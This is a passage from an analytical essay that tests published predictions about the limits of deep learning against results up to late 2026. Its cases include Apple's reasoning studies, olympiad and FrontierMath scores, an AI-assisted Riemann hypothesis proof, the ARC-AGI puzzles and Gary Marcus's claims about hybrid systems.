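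Chance is a less convincing explanation for why so many models did better on the original questions, although the 21 results are not independent because every model answered the same hundred questions. Some models had probably seen the originals in training. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, which counts against a claim about language models in general.

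The kiwi experiment is better evidence. Subtracting the small kiwis is what we would expect from a system that has learned that numbers in word problems are usually there for a reason. A child taught on similar exercises might do the same, and we would probably conclude that the child had fallen for a trick question, not that the child couldn't reason. The experiment shows that these models were easy to mislead. It doesn't show whether later models would be, and the paper leaves that open by referring to "current" models.

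### Apple's puzzles

The next year, several of the same researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Developers train these models to write long chains of intermediate steps. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the work. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and getting people across a river.

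The team took 25 samples per puzzle and model and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per sample. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper describes the collapse as a "fundamental" limitation and reports that the models didn't improve even when the team gave them an algorithm.

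*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which acknowledges that the model Claude Opus did most of the writing, objects that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out an answer. One of its two main complaints is that some of the river puzzles have no solution. In the river puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, but that boat can't get six or more pairs across. Their scoring counted these impossible puzzles as failures of the model. The complaint is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which has a solution in 11 crossings, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves. This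 suggests that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and perhaps also that the model had seen many more Tower of Hanoi puzzles than river crossings.

The other complaint is that long solutions exceed the output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, which take 8,191 moves. So the limit explains the failures on the largest towers. But by Marcus's reading, Claude solved a little under 80 percent of seven-disk towers and almost no eight-disk ones, which take only 255 moves, well within the limit.

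A constant error rate per move doesn't explain this either. An eighth disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant rate would square the chance of success, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.64. The actual drop was much steeper. One possible explanation is that the models, which tended to write less on longer puzzles, stopped working through the moves and guessed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* takes this as a sign that the models have some awareness of their limits on length. It also reports that models did very well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this program is in many textbooks.

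The study therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which often failed to carry out a long, simple procedure without tools. People are also bad at this and would use a pencil or a computer. Calling the limit fundamental implies that later models of the same kind would also hit it, and that their reasoning would break down on problems of comparable depth. Mathematics competitions tested this within weeks.

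### Two olympiads in one year

In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave several leading reasoning models the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of their release. The contest requires full proofs, so a lucky guess earns little credit. Experienced human judges marked the attempts out of 42. The models averaged less than 5 percent of the marks. Their attempts skipped essential steps, relied on unproved assumptions and usually included a claim to have solved the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out just as the team finished, scored about 24 percent.

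In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The best publicly available model fell short of a bronze medal on the same problems. The testers had correctly described the models available in March, but anyone who took their result as evidence of a lasting limit was proved wrong within four months.

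How these systems reached gold bears on Marcus's core claim. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, his 2024 review of his own predictions, Marcus cited AlphaGeometry as support for hybrid systems. AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. A few months later, its successor and a system that wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 international olympiad. That was a success for his approach, but the systems that won gold in 2025 used neither a symbolic engine nor a proof checker. Their developers had trained them further on reasoning and let them use a lot of computing power on each problem.

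The core rules out this sort of result, in which a network reasons well about unfamiliar problems without symbolic tools. Marcus can still point out that olympiad problems are of familiar types and that solving five out of six does not make a network reliable.

In the 2024 review, Marcus also repeated his claim that the measures that improve with scale don't capture "genuine comprehension". The claim can't go in the register as it stands, because he doesn't name a result that would show comprehension.

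### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Clever teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon, but many FrontierMath problems would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that models had reached 94 percent in September 2026.

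FrontierMath problems have definite answers, usually numbers, so that a computer can mark them. A model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut, without the proof a mathematician would want. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, which is a reason to be careful with its models' scores. Neither concern applies to a complete proof of a previously unproved result.

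Several such proofs appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that fluid speeds in the equations can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, so it is unclear how much of the central idea came from people.

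Mathematicians have a smooth formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library has verified it. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035.

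In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes starting with two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, then leading the way to a realistic setting that resembled it. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times that a function has the same zero, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were trying to replace it with theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how many of these to chain together, a number that grows as the square root of the quantity under study. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

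Alpöge works for Anthropic and so has a reason to give Claude credit, though mathematicians also have reasons to claim credit for themselves. By this account, humans contributed a lot at the beginning, by choosing the ideas and where to try them, and much less afterwards. The proof is very strong evidence that a language model can contribute new and difficult steps to an argument that was not in its training data, though it is not evidence that Claude could have solved the problem alone.

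Claude's result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only replicate reasoning steps they have seen. It could be described as a recombination of known techniques, but so could the methods descended from Stepanov's in general and most human mathematics. If recombination is enough to solve one of the hardest problems in the subject, describing a model's work that way no longer identifies a limit on what it can do.

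The proof checker deserves some of the credit, since it catches mistakes that would otherwise ruin an argument of this length. A critic who holds that networks need symbolic tools can count Claude with Lean as a hybrid system. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid. It doesn't help choose among valid steps, endlessly many of which lead nowhere. The suggestion about theta lifts came from the network. The Riemann proof doesn't refute the claim that networks alone can't be trusted to carry out long proofs without error, but it counts against the claim that they can't come up with the reasoning.

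### Where limit claims may still hold

The best candidate for a correct skeptical prediction about reasoning concerns how AI would get better at it. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to measure how well a system handles new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet argued that enlarging language models would not be enough to solve them, because each puzzle has its own rule and memory is of little use.

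For several years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Size was not the main reason, because GPT-4.5 got only about 10 percent two months later. It was OpenAI's largest model yet, but it was not trained to write out long reasoning. So Chollet's claim that scaling up text prediction would not solve the puzzles looks right, or at least nobody has shown it wrong. The broader claim that no language model would solve them turned out to be false.

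Reasoning models improve with more computing power, both in training and when they answer, as defenders of the scaling hypothesis can point out. But developers had to change what they trained the models to do before this kind of scaling could help.

Chollet and colleagues have since released harder versions. The leading models at first scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 percent within a year. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose goals the player has to discover without instructions. The best models scored below 1 percent at its launch. Scores on the earlier versions also started low and then rose, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Still, researchers have repeatedly designed tasks that are easy for people and very hard for the best models of the time,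 which would be surprising if the models reasoned just as people do.

Reacting to the Riemann proof, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected the methods behind it to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because a checker can quickly mark millions of attempts. But no such checker exists for choosing a research question or designing new AI tests, where METR found models still falling short.

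The Riemann proof illustrates the gap. Alpöge admits presenting a complete argument before mastering the surrounding mathematics, and the work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer check makes the proof very likely to satisfy him, but that he does not understand it yet. Writing a good explanation for mathematicians would be open-ended work, since Lean can't check whether an explanation is good. A critic could predict that models will keep finding proofs much faster than they produce explanations that people find illuminating. That would be a useful claim about limits if the critic also said who would judge the explanations, and by when.

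### Entries for the register

The theorems themselves don't belong in the register because they are not predictions. The US olympiad result doesn't belong there either, because the testers described only the models available at the time.

| Claim | What would refute it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: adding layers to perceptrons will be "sterile" | Useful learning in networks with several layers | Refuted by the 1980s; offered as an intuition |
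| Minsky and Papert, 1988: networks trained by gradient descent will fail to scale up | Large networks that gradient descent trains successfully | Refuted |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no model trained only to predict text can complete "Three plus five equals" | Reliable answers from such a model | Refuted in 2020 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024, if extended to later models: language models only replicate reasoning steps from their training data | Correct solutions that need substantially new steps | Refuted by research mathematics; the original claim concerned current models |
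| Shojaee and colleagues, 2025: reasoning models face a fundamental limit as problems get more complex | Success on much deeper problems by models of the same kind | Refuted as a general claim; the failures on long procedures by hand were real |
| Marcus, 2020: networks without symbolic machinery or tools will not reason reliably in unfamiliar situations | Reliable success on new problems with tools switched off | Weakened by the olympiad gold of 2025; open as to reliability |
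| Chollet, 2019 onward: scaling up text prediction alone will not solve ARC-AGI-1 | A high score by a larger model without training in reasoning | Not refuted; GPT-4.5 was a serious test |
| Tao, 2024, not a skeptic of deep learning: FrontierMath will resist AI for at least several years | A high score sooner | Failed; 94 percent in under two years |

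## Sorting the replies to failed predictions

When a prediction about deep learning's limits fails, critics usually give one of five replies: the test was bad, the system passed without understanding anything, the system was really a hybrid, a person did the hard part, or the true limit is some other ability. Any of these can be reasonable. By Lakatos's standard, a reply is progressive if the critic goes on to predict something new and that prediction comes true.

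| Reply | A use that predicts something new | An ad hoc use |
|---|---|---|
| The test was contaminated or invalid | Scores will fall on fresh questions of equal difficulty | The model must have seen the answers somewhere |
| Performance is not understanding | A system without understanding will fail at this other named task | It still doesn't *really* understand |
| The system is a hybrid, not pure scaling | The network will fail without these named symbolic parts | Some part of the system is ordinary code |
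| A human did the crucial part | The same system will fail on similar problems without an expert | A human chose the problem |
| The real limit is the next ability | The core implies failure at this ability, where rivals expect success | There are still things it can't do |

Claims in the middle column can turn out to be wrong. Claims in the right column provide very little evidence because no result could count against them.

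### Bad tests, missing understanding and the next ability

Critics who suspect that a model has seen the test questions can write new ones and check whether its score falls. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school arithmetic and found lower scores for most models, though hardly any drop for GPT-4o. The suspicion was reasonable in that case, but it makes much less sense when a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, because the training data contained no proof to memorise.

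Marcus has used the reply about understanding in both untestable and testable forms. His untestable complaint about "genuine comprehension" was already in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. But *Deep Learning* (2018) had proposed a test in which a system would watch an arbitrary video and answer open questions about it, such as who the protagonist is and what will happen if the antagonist succeeds. He argued that no training set could cover every such case, so the system would have to draw inferences from what it knows about the world. A critic who proposes a test like this has to accept a good score as evidence of understanding, or at least explain beforehand why it wouldn't be.

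Emily Bender has moved away from tests of this kind. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable at all. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and base their case on problems with the systems, the companies behind them and the governments that defer to those companies. They could be right about all of that however capable the models become. But in 2020 Bender and Koller named a sum that they said no pure text predictor would complete, and the later papers contain no comparable prediction about what machines can't do.

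Among skeptics who reply to a failed prediction by moving to the next ability, François Chollet has done it best. Each of his harder sets of puzzles was too difficult for the best models of the day, so each move made a new prediction that was confirmed. But the confirmations are lasting less time, about five years for the first set and about one for the second.

Marcus did less well with the Tower of Hanoi. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve the puzzle. The core of his programme implies that they would fail on bigger towers, since the rule for moving the disks is the same for any number of them. But he would have earned more credit by predicting how models of the same kind would do on other problems that take many steps, such as the olympiad problems on which they won gold within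 weeks.

### Who did the work on the Riemann hypothesis

Two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that many people were misreading it. His post, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, contains several of the standard replies, some better than others.

Marcus wrote that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge had guided the work over a period of months, which fits Alpöge's own account. This also suggests, though Marcus didn't say so, that the same model will not prove a comparable theorem without a mathematician of that quality. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September is some evidence against this prediction, but it is hard to use because the origin of the method is disputed. A proper test has to specify how much human help a proof can involve and still count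 against the prediction. If choosing the problem is already too much help, the reply can hardly ever fail, because a person will nearly always have chosen it.

Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long, "hardly elegant", and had so far produced no new techniques that he had heard of. The objection about length held for three days, until Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as *AI #196* reports (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had predicted in his announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", a risky prediction that proved correct.

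The point about techniques has held up better. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his independent check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's own checker, then ran a second, separately written checker on everything the theorems depend on, and found no errors. He is also writing a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, which the draft doesn't prove. Mathematicians are still working out what they can learn from the proof.

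Marcus's strongest point is that mathematics is a special case. Claude had Lean to check its steps, and it had mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and his published forecasts support this. In *Review of past predictions*, from the turn of 2025, he suggested that models like o1 might do well where developers could create good synthetic data but be "only incrementally better than GPT-4" in other domains. He gave this prediction low confidence and limited it to 2025, but its first half was specific and correct. The gap between models' performance on checkable work and on other work is now the most promising subject for skeptics to study.

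His comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about tax law. The comparison implies that whatever produced the Riemann proof will have little effect outside mathematics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the opposite for anything that people can test. Their disagreement would make a good entry for the register if either of them named a field and a date.

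Critics might also have said that AI companies announce only the famous problems that suit their models. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as replying that this was a fair question about the earlier results, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

### Did Marcus predict hybrid systems?

The hybrid reply is the skeptics' strongest, because Marcus recommended hybrid systems long before coding agents existed. In a 2026 post on X, which the aggregator traeai reproduces, he says he stated "completely explicitly" in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need neurosymbolic supplements. He calls Claude Code "absolute vindication".

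His 2018 wording was more tentative than that. *Deep Learning* lists four places to look for something better: unsupervised learning, symbol manipulation, psychology and harder challenge problems. Marcus wrote that the right move "may be" to combine neural networks, which are good at classifying what they perceive, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. He wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many". He also qualified most of his ten criticisms, which are listed in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). For example, he wrote that deep learning "thus far" was data hungry and shallow, and had struggled with open-ended inference. These criticisms describe deep learning as it was in 2018, so later progress doesn't refute them.

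The same paper contains a firmer claim that Marcus doesn't bring up now. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, were recommending unsupervised learning. In LeCun's version, a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, such as the next frame of a video from the one before. Marcus thought this useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Language models learn this way, with tokens in place of frames, and their most surprising improvement has been in open-ended inference. Marcus also saw no advance towards interpretability, and he was largely right about that.

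By March 2022 he was more definite. In the Nautilus essay he called hybrid AI "the best way forward" and wrote that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. He argued that much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, that networks struggled even with arithmetic, that symbols are better suited to reasoning through complex scenarios, and that nobody can see why a network gives the answer it does. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, where a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

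Some of Marcus's rivals did deny that symbols were worth pursuing. By his account, Hinton gave a talk in 2015 comparing them to the aether, which physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Hinton later told European leaders that investing in symbolic approaches would be a "huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. Marcus complained in 2020 that Hinton had not written anything lengthy in recent years to explain why.

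Other researchers disagreed with Marcus about whether designers had to build symbols into a network or the network could learn to use them. A 2022 reply in the magazine Noema reports that many people in deep learning thought networks were already doing symbolic reasoning.

The two predictions here differ greatly in novelty. The first is that reliable AI will need symbolic machinery, built in by its designers, to do the reasoning. Leading rivals rejected this, so Marcus would deserve a lot of credit if it came true. The second is that AI systems will run ordinary programs when that helps. Hardly anyone denied this, and people who work with computers routinely do the same.

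### What Marcus now counts as a hybrid

The systems that Marcus claims for his side use symbols in quite different ways:

- In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine carries out the deductions and the network suggests what to add to the diagram. This is close to what he recommended in 2018.
- In Claude Code, the network decides what to do, writes the code and interprets the results. Conventional software runs the loop around it.
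- In R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a set of rules marks some of the answers during training. The finished model works without those rules.

In February 2025, Marcus counted R1 as a success for neurosymbolic AI, writing "Neurosymbolic for the win!" in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. This is the clearest ad hoc use of the reply. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. If that training makes a model a hybrid, nearly every reasoning model is one, and his prediction has almost no content.

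But Marcus was already stretching the word before his predictions failed. In 2022 he counted Google Search as a hybrid, along with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combines networks with a search through possible moves. In 2020 he had admitted that it is not always easy to tell whether a system is a hybrid. The Nautilus essay suggests that embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words, look remarkably like symbols, which would make every language model partly symbolic. The essay also draws a better distinction, between having symbols and processing them by algebraic rules, but Marcus hasn't applied it consistently.

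Marcus's treatment of coding agents at least includes a causal claim. In April 2026, he wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling, and pointed to the 486 branch points in the program at its centre. An engineer could test this by keeping the program and swapping in a language model from 2023, then restoring the current model and replacing the program with a very simple loop. If Marcus is right, the second change should hurt performance more. Programmers tried something like the first change in 2023, when they ran GPT-4 in loops with projects such as AutoGPT, and those agents tended to get stuck. This weakly suggests that the network matters more.

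Mathlib is better evidence for Marcus's view than Claude Code is. It is a large store of explicit, abstract knowledge that people wrote down in symbols, and giving hybrid systems such a store is the second step of the plan he published in 2020. The extent to which the Riemann proof relies on Mathlib is a little awkward for anyone who thinks networks can learn everything they need from raw text. The difficulty for Marcus is that the network chose among the steps, and that models had already won olympiad gold without a proof checker.

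According to Lakatos, a programme is in trouble as long as it gives only post-hoc explanations of chance discoveries or of facts "anticipated by, and discovered in, a rival programme" (quoted in Branahl, 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*). Coding agents came from companies that believe in scaling, and Marcus explained them afterwards. His explanation was not entirely post hoc, since he had expected useful systems to combine neural networks with conventional code, but he didn't predict coding agents or when they would start to work. In February 2025, he conceded that in his 2022 essay he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing reports from web sources, might do.

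Researchers who follow the hybrid heuristic are still making discoveries, which counts in its favour. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural entry from the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the combination did better than either part alone. Google's best model had reached about 85 percent on the same benchmark, so this approach does not compete on accuracy. But its low cost is a surprising result, and the scaling hypothesis gave nobody a reason to look for it.

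Marcus could repair the hybrid reply fairly easily. He would have to say which parts of a system count as symbolic and predict what the network will fail to do without them. He could also predict that the hand-written part of successful agents will do more of the work over time, whereas most of his rivals would expect it to do less.

### "I said it would never work"

Marcus's description of his target has narrowed. In December 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he described it as the idea that enlarging language models would by itself produce artificial general intelligence, and wrote, "I said it would never work. It didn't." He described the 2022 essay similarly in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

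Marcus was arguing partly against that idea in 2022, but he also wrote that deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps close to diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large step forward. In the February 2025 post, Marcus says he had been "agnostic" about how many more leaps there would be, and that a single further leap is "broadly consistent" with his warnings. That describes the 2022 essay accurately, since it gives no number. But if the essay was equally consistent with one more leap and with none, it made no prediction about GPT-4.

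The narrower claim, that scale would not be enough, has done reasonably well. It was novel, because prominent people did expect scale to be enough. Models then solved Chollet's first puzzles through training in reasoning, not through greater size. Marcus reasonably counts this as support for his view that AI would need techniques beyond pure language models. He gets only part of the credit, because the technique that worked was more training for the network, not the built-in symbolic machinery he had recommended. His "It didn't" is also premature, because later results could still refute a claim that scale will never be enough.

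### When predicting a failure counts

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams notes. Nearly everyone expected AI to fail, so the novel prediction was that it would succeed. A skeptic who predicted failure at that time would have earned almost no credit for being right, and the prediction turned out to be false.

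In his annual forecast at the turn of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of those 17 as correct. Few people in AI publish dated forecasts and later review them. He also admits mistakes, such as having been "flat out wrong" about how much money investors would give OpenAI.

But nine of the 17 predictions were that existing conditions would continue, including hallucinations (confident false statements), reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits, modest profits and light American regulation. A person with no theory of AI who assumed that 2025 would resemble 2024 would have got those right too. Several others are about money or law, so they should be recorded separately.

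Some people did disagree with a few of Marcus's predictions. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive around the end of 2025, and Marcus said there would be no general intelligence in 2025. He also predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable outside narrow uses. He forecast that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, which contradicted Hinton, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. That forecast would have been bold in 2016, but by 2025 most people expected the same.

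Perhaps the best prediction on the list was one that Marcus marked as low confidence, that 2025 might bring no model generally accepted as the size of leap people expected from GPT-5. OpenAI released a model under that name in August, and many users were disappointed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, quotes Marcus calling it "underwhelming" and "not the quantum leap" people had expected. The company's leaders had encouraged people to expect more, so this was a novel prediction about ability, and it roughly came true.

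### The bet with Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It is probably the best entry that any skeptic has supplied for a register, because it names the tasks, the date and the judges' powers. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
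- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language or by working with a non-expert.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

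Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The systems may be somewhat tailored to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At face value, those stakes make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Marcus needs a chance of only about 9 percent, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he is, and both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both have also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake.

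The threshold favours Marcus because he wins if AI fails at any three tasks. AI could do everything on the list except produce the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries, and Brundage would still lose.

The bet is still open, with about thirteen months left. At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and that maybe none had solved any. The task of converting proofs now looks much closer to being solved than it did then, since Claude put the whole Riemann proof into Lean. But the amended terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which is a stricter test of reliability than one spectacular case. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the condition for discoveries because Alpöge contributed too much to it.

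Marcus agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability, so losing would count against his forecasts about timing, but it would not refute the core of his programme. The terms don't exclude hybrid systems, and the winning systems would almost certainly use tools, so he could lose the bet and still claim the result for neurosymbolic AI.

### From ability to speed

Some skeptics now dispute only how fast AI will improve and how much it will change things. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so limit how fast AI changes things. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. Williams defends a "responsible AI scepticism" that gives up talk of stochastic parrots and of deep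 learning hitting a wall. He accepts that people who expect superintelligence are right about the direction of change, and disputes only its speed and scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, before the olympiad golds and long before the Riemann proof. For them, then, it was not one more retreat from "it can't" to "it won't matter soon". They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Their core is about institutions, so it is better to treat their view as a new programme than as a patch on Marcus's or Bender's.

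It does make predictions that its rivals reject. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, while many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI soon taking over open-ended research. Kapoor's team is testing this with CRUX, a series of tests that give agents long, messy tasks, including original AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' first papers, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

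One round of rejections modestly confirms the claim that there is a growing chasm. The chasm may already have stopped growing, since METR's staff saw AI improve a lot within a year at designing tests, which is an open-ended job. If the CRUX reviewers start accepting papers in 2027, the claim that there is a chasm at all will be hard to defend.

The claims about institutions need dates even more, because anyone can go on saying for years that change will be slower than enthusiasts expect. Williams acknowledges that he knows of no knockdown argument for this kind of skepticism. For now, it is a young programme with new content and an early success, and Lakatos wanted people to be patient with such programmes.

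Marcus has made a partly similar shift, but towards financial arguments. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he writes that even if the systems improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are spending. He has made financial warnings since August 2023, so the shift wasn't sudden.

### A third verdict, and a verdict for each position

A programme can also be stuck for external reasons. Branahl proposes "stagnant" as a neutral verdict for programmes that nobody can currently judge. A programme is stagnant if it has gone too long without empirical success, no rival is doing better, something outside its control prevents the decisive tests, and the problem is too important to drop. Branahl has fundamental physics in mind, where some experiments are beyond any technology or budget.

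Skeptics about deep learning can't generally use this defence, because they have a rival that keeps producing results and their claims are quick to test. A reader of MetaFilter checked Chomsky's example sentence within the hour. Marcus's narrow claim, that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence, comes closest to stagnation. Companies now change their training methods and add tools as they scale, so probably nobody will spend billions of dollars to test scaling alone. Even this claim doesn't meet the condition about rivals.

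The verdicts below therefore keep to Lakatos's own two terms.

| Position | New predictions and their outcomes | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, on machines | Networks learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones; contested, with direct evidence against | Mildly degenerating: new content, no clear success |
| Marcus's core: reliable intelligence needs built-in symbolic operations | Useful systems would be hybrids; true in a loose sense that few rivals denied | Degenerating, mainly because "hybrid" now covers so much; he could still repair it |
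| Marcus's narrower claim: scaling alone will not be enough | AI would need new techniques; true, though not the ones he recommended | Modestly progressive up to 2025, and now hard to test |
| Bender and Koller, on meaning | None about performance since 2020 | Degenerating as a limit claim; the criticism of companies and harms is outside the test |
| LeCun, on text prediction | Long outputs would need a redesign; false where results are checkable | Degenerating; his alternative to text prediction is still open |
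| Chollet, on new kinds of puzzle | Leading models would fail each new set; true at each launch, then overtaken twice | Progressive, with successes that last less and less time |
| Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and Williams, on speed | Open-ended work will lag and institutions will set the pace; one early confirmation | Possibly progressive, and too young to judge |

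## Whether the scaling programme has done better

Lakatos judged a research programme against its rivals, so the skeptics' poor record means less if the scaling hypothesis has done just as badly. Its supporters have also made forecasts that failed, and since 2024 they have changed their minds about what to scale.

### Core, belt and heuristic

The computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back on seventy years of AI research in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had built their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while, but general methods of learning and search overtook those programs as computers became faster. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models improve with size so regularly that an equation can describe the improvement. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern went further the same year,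 arguing that larger networks would develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data.

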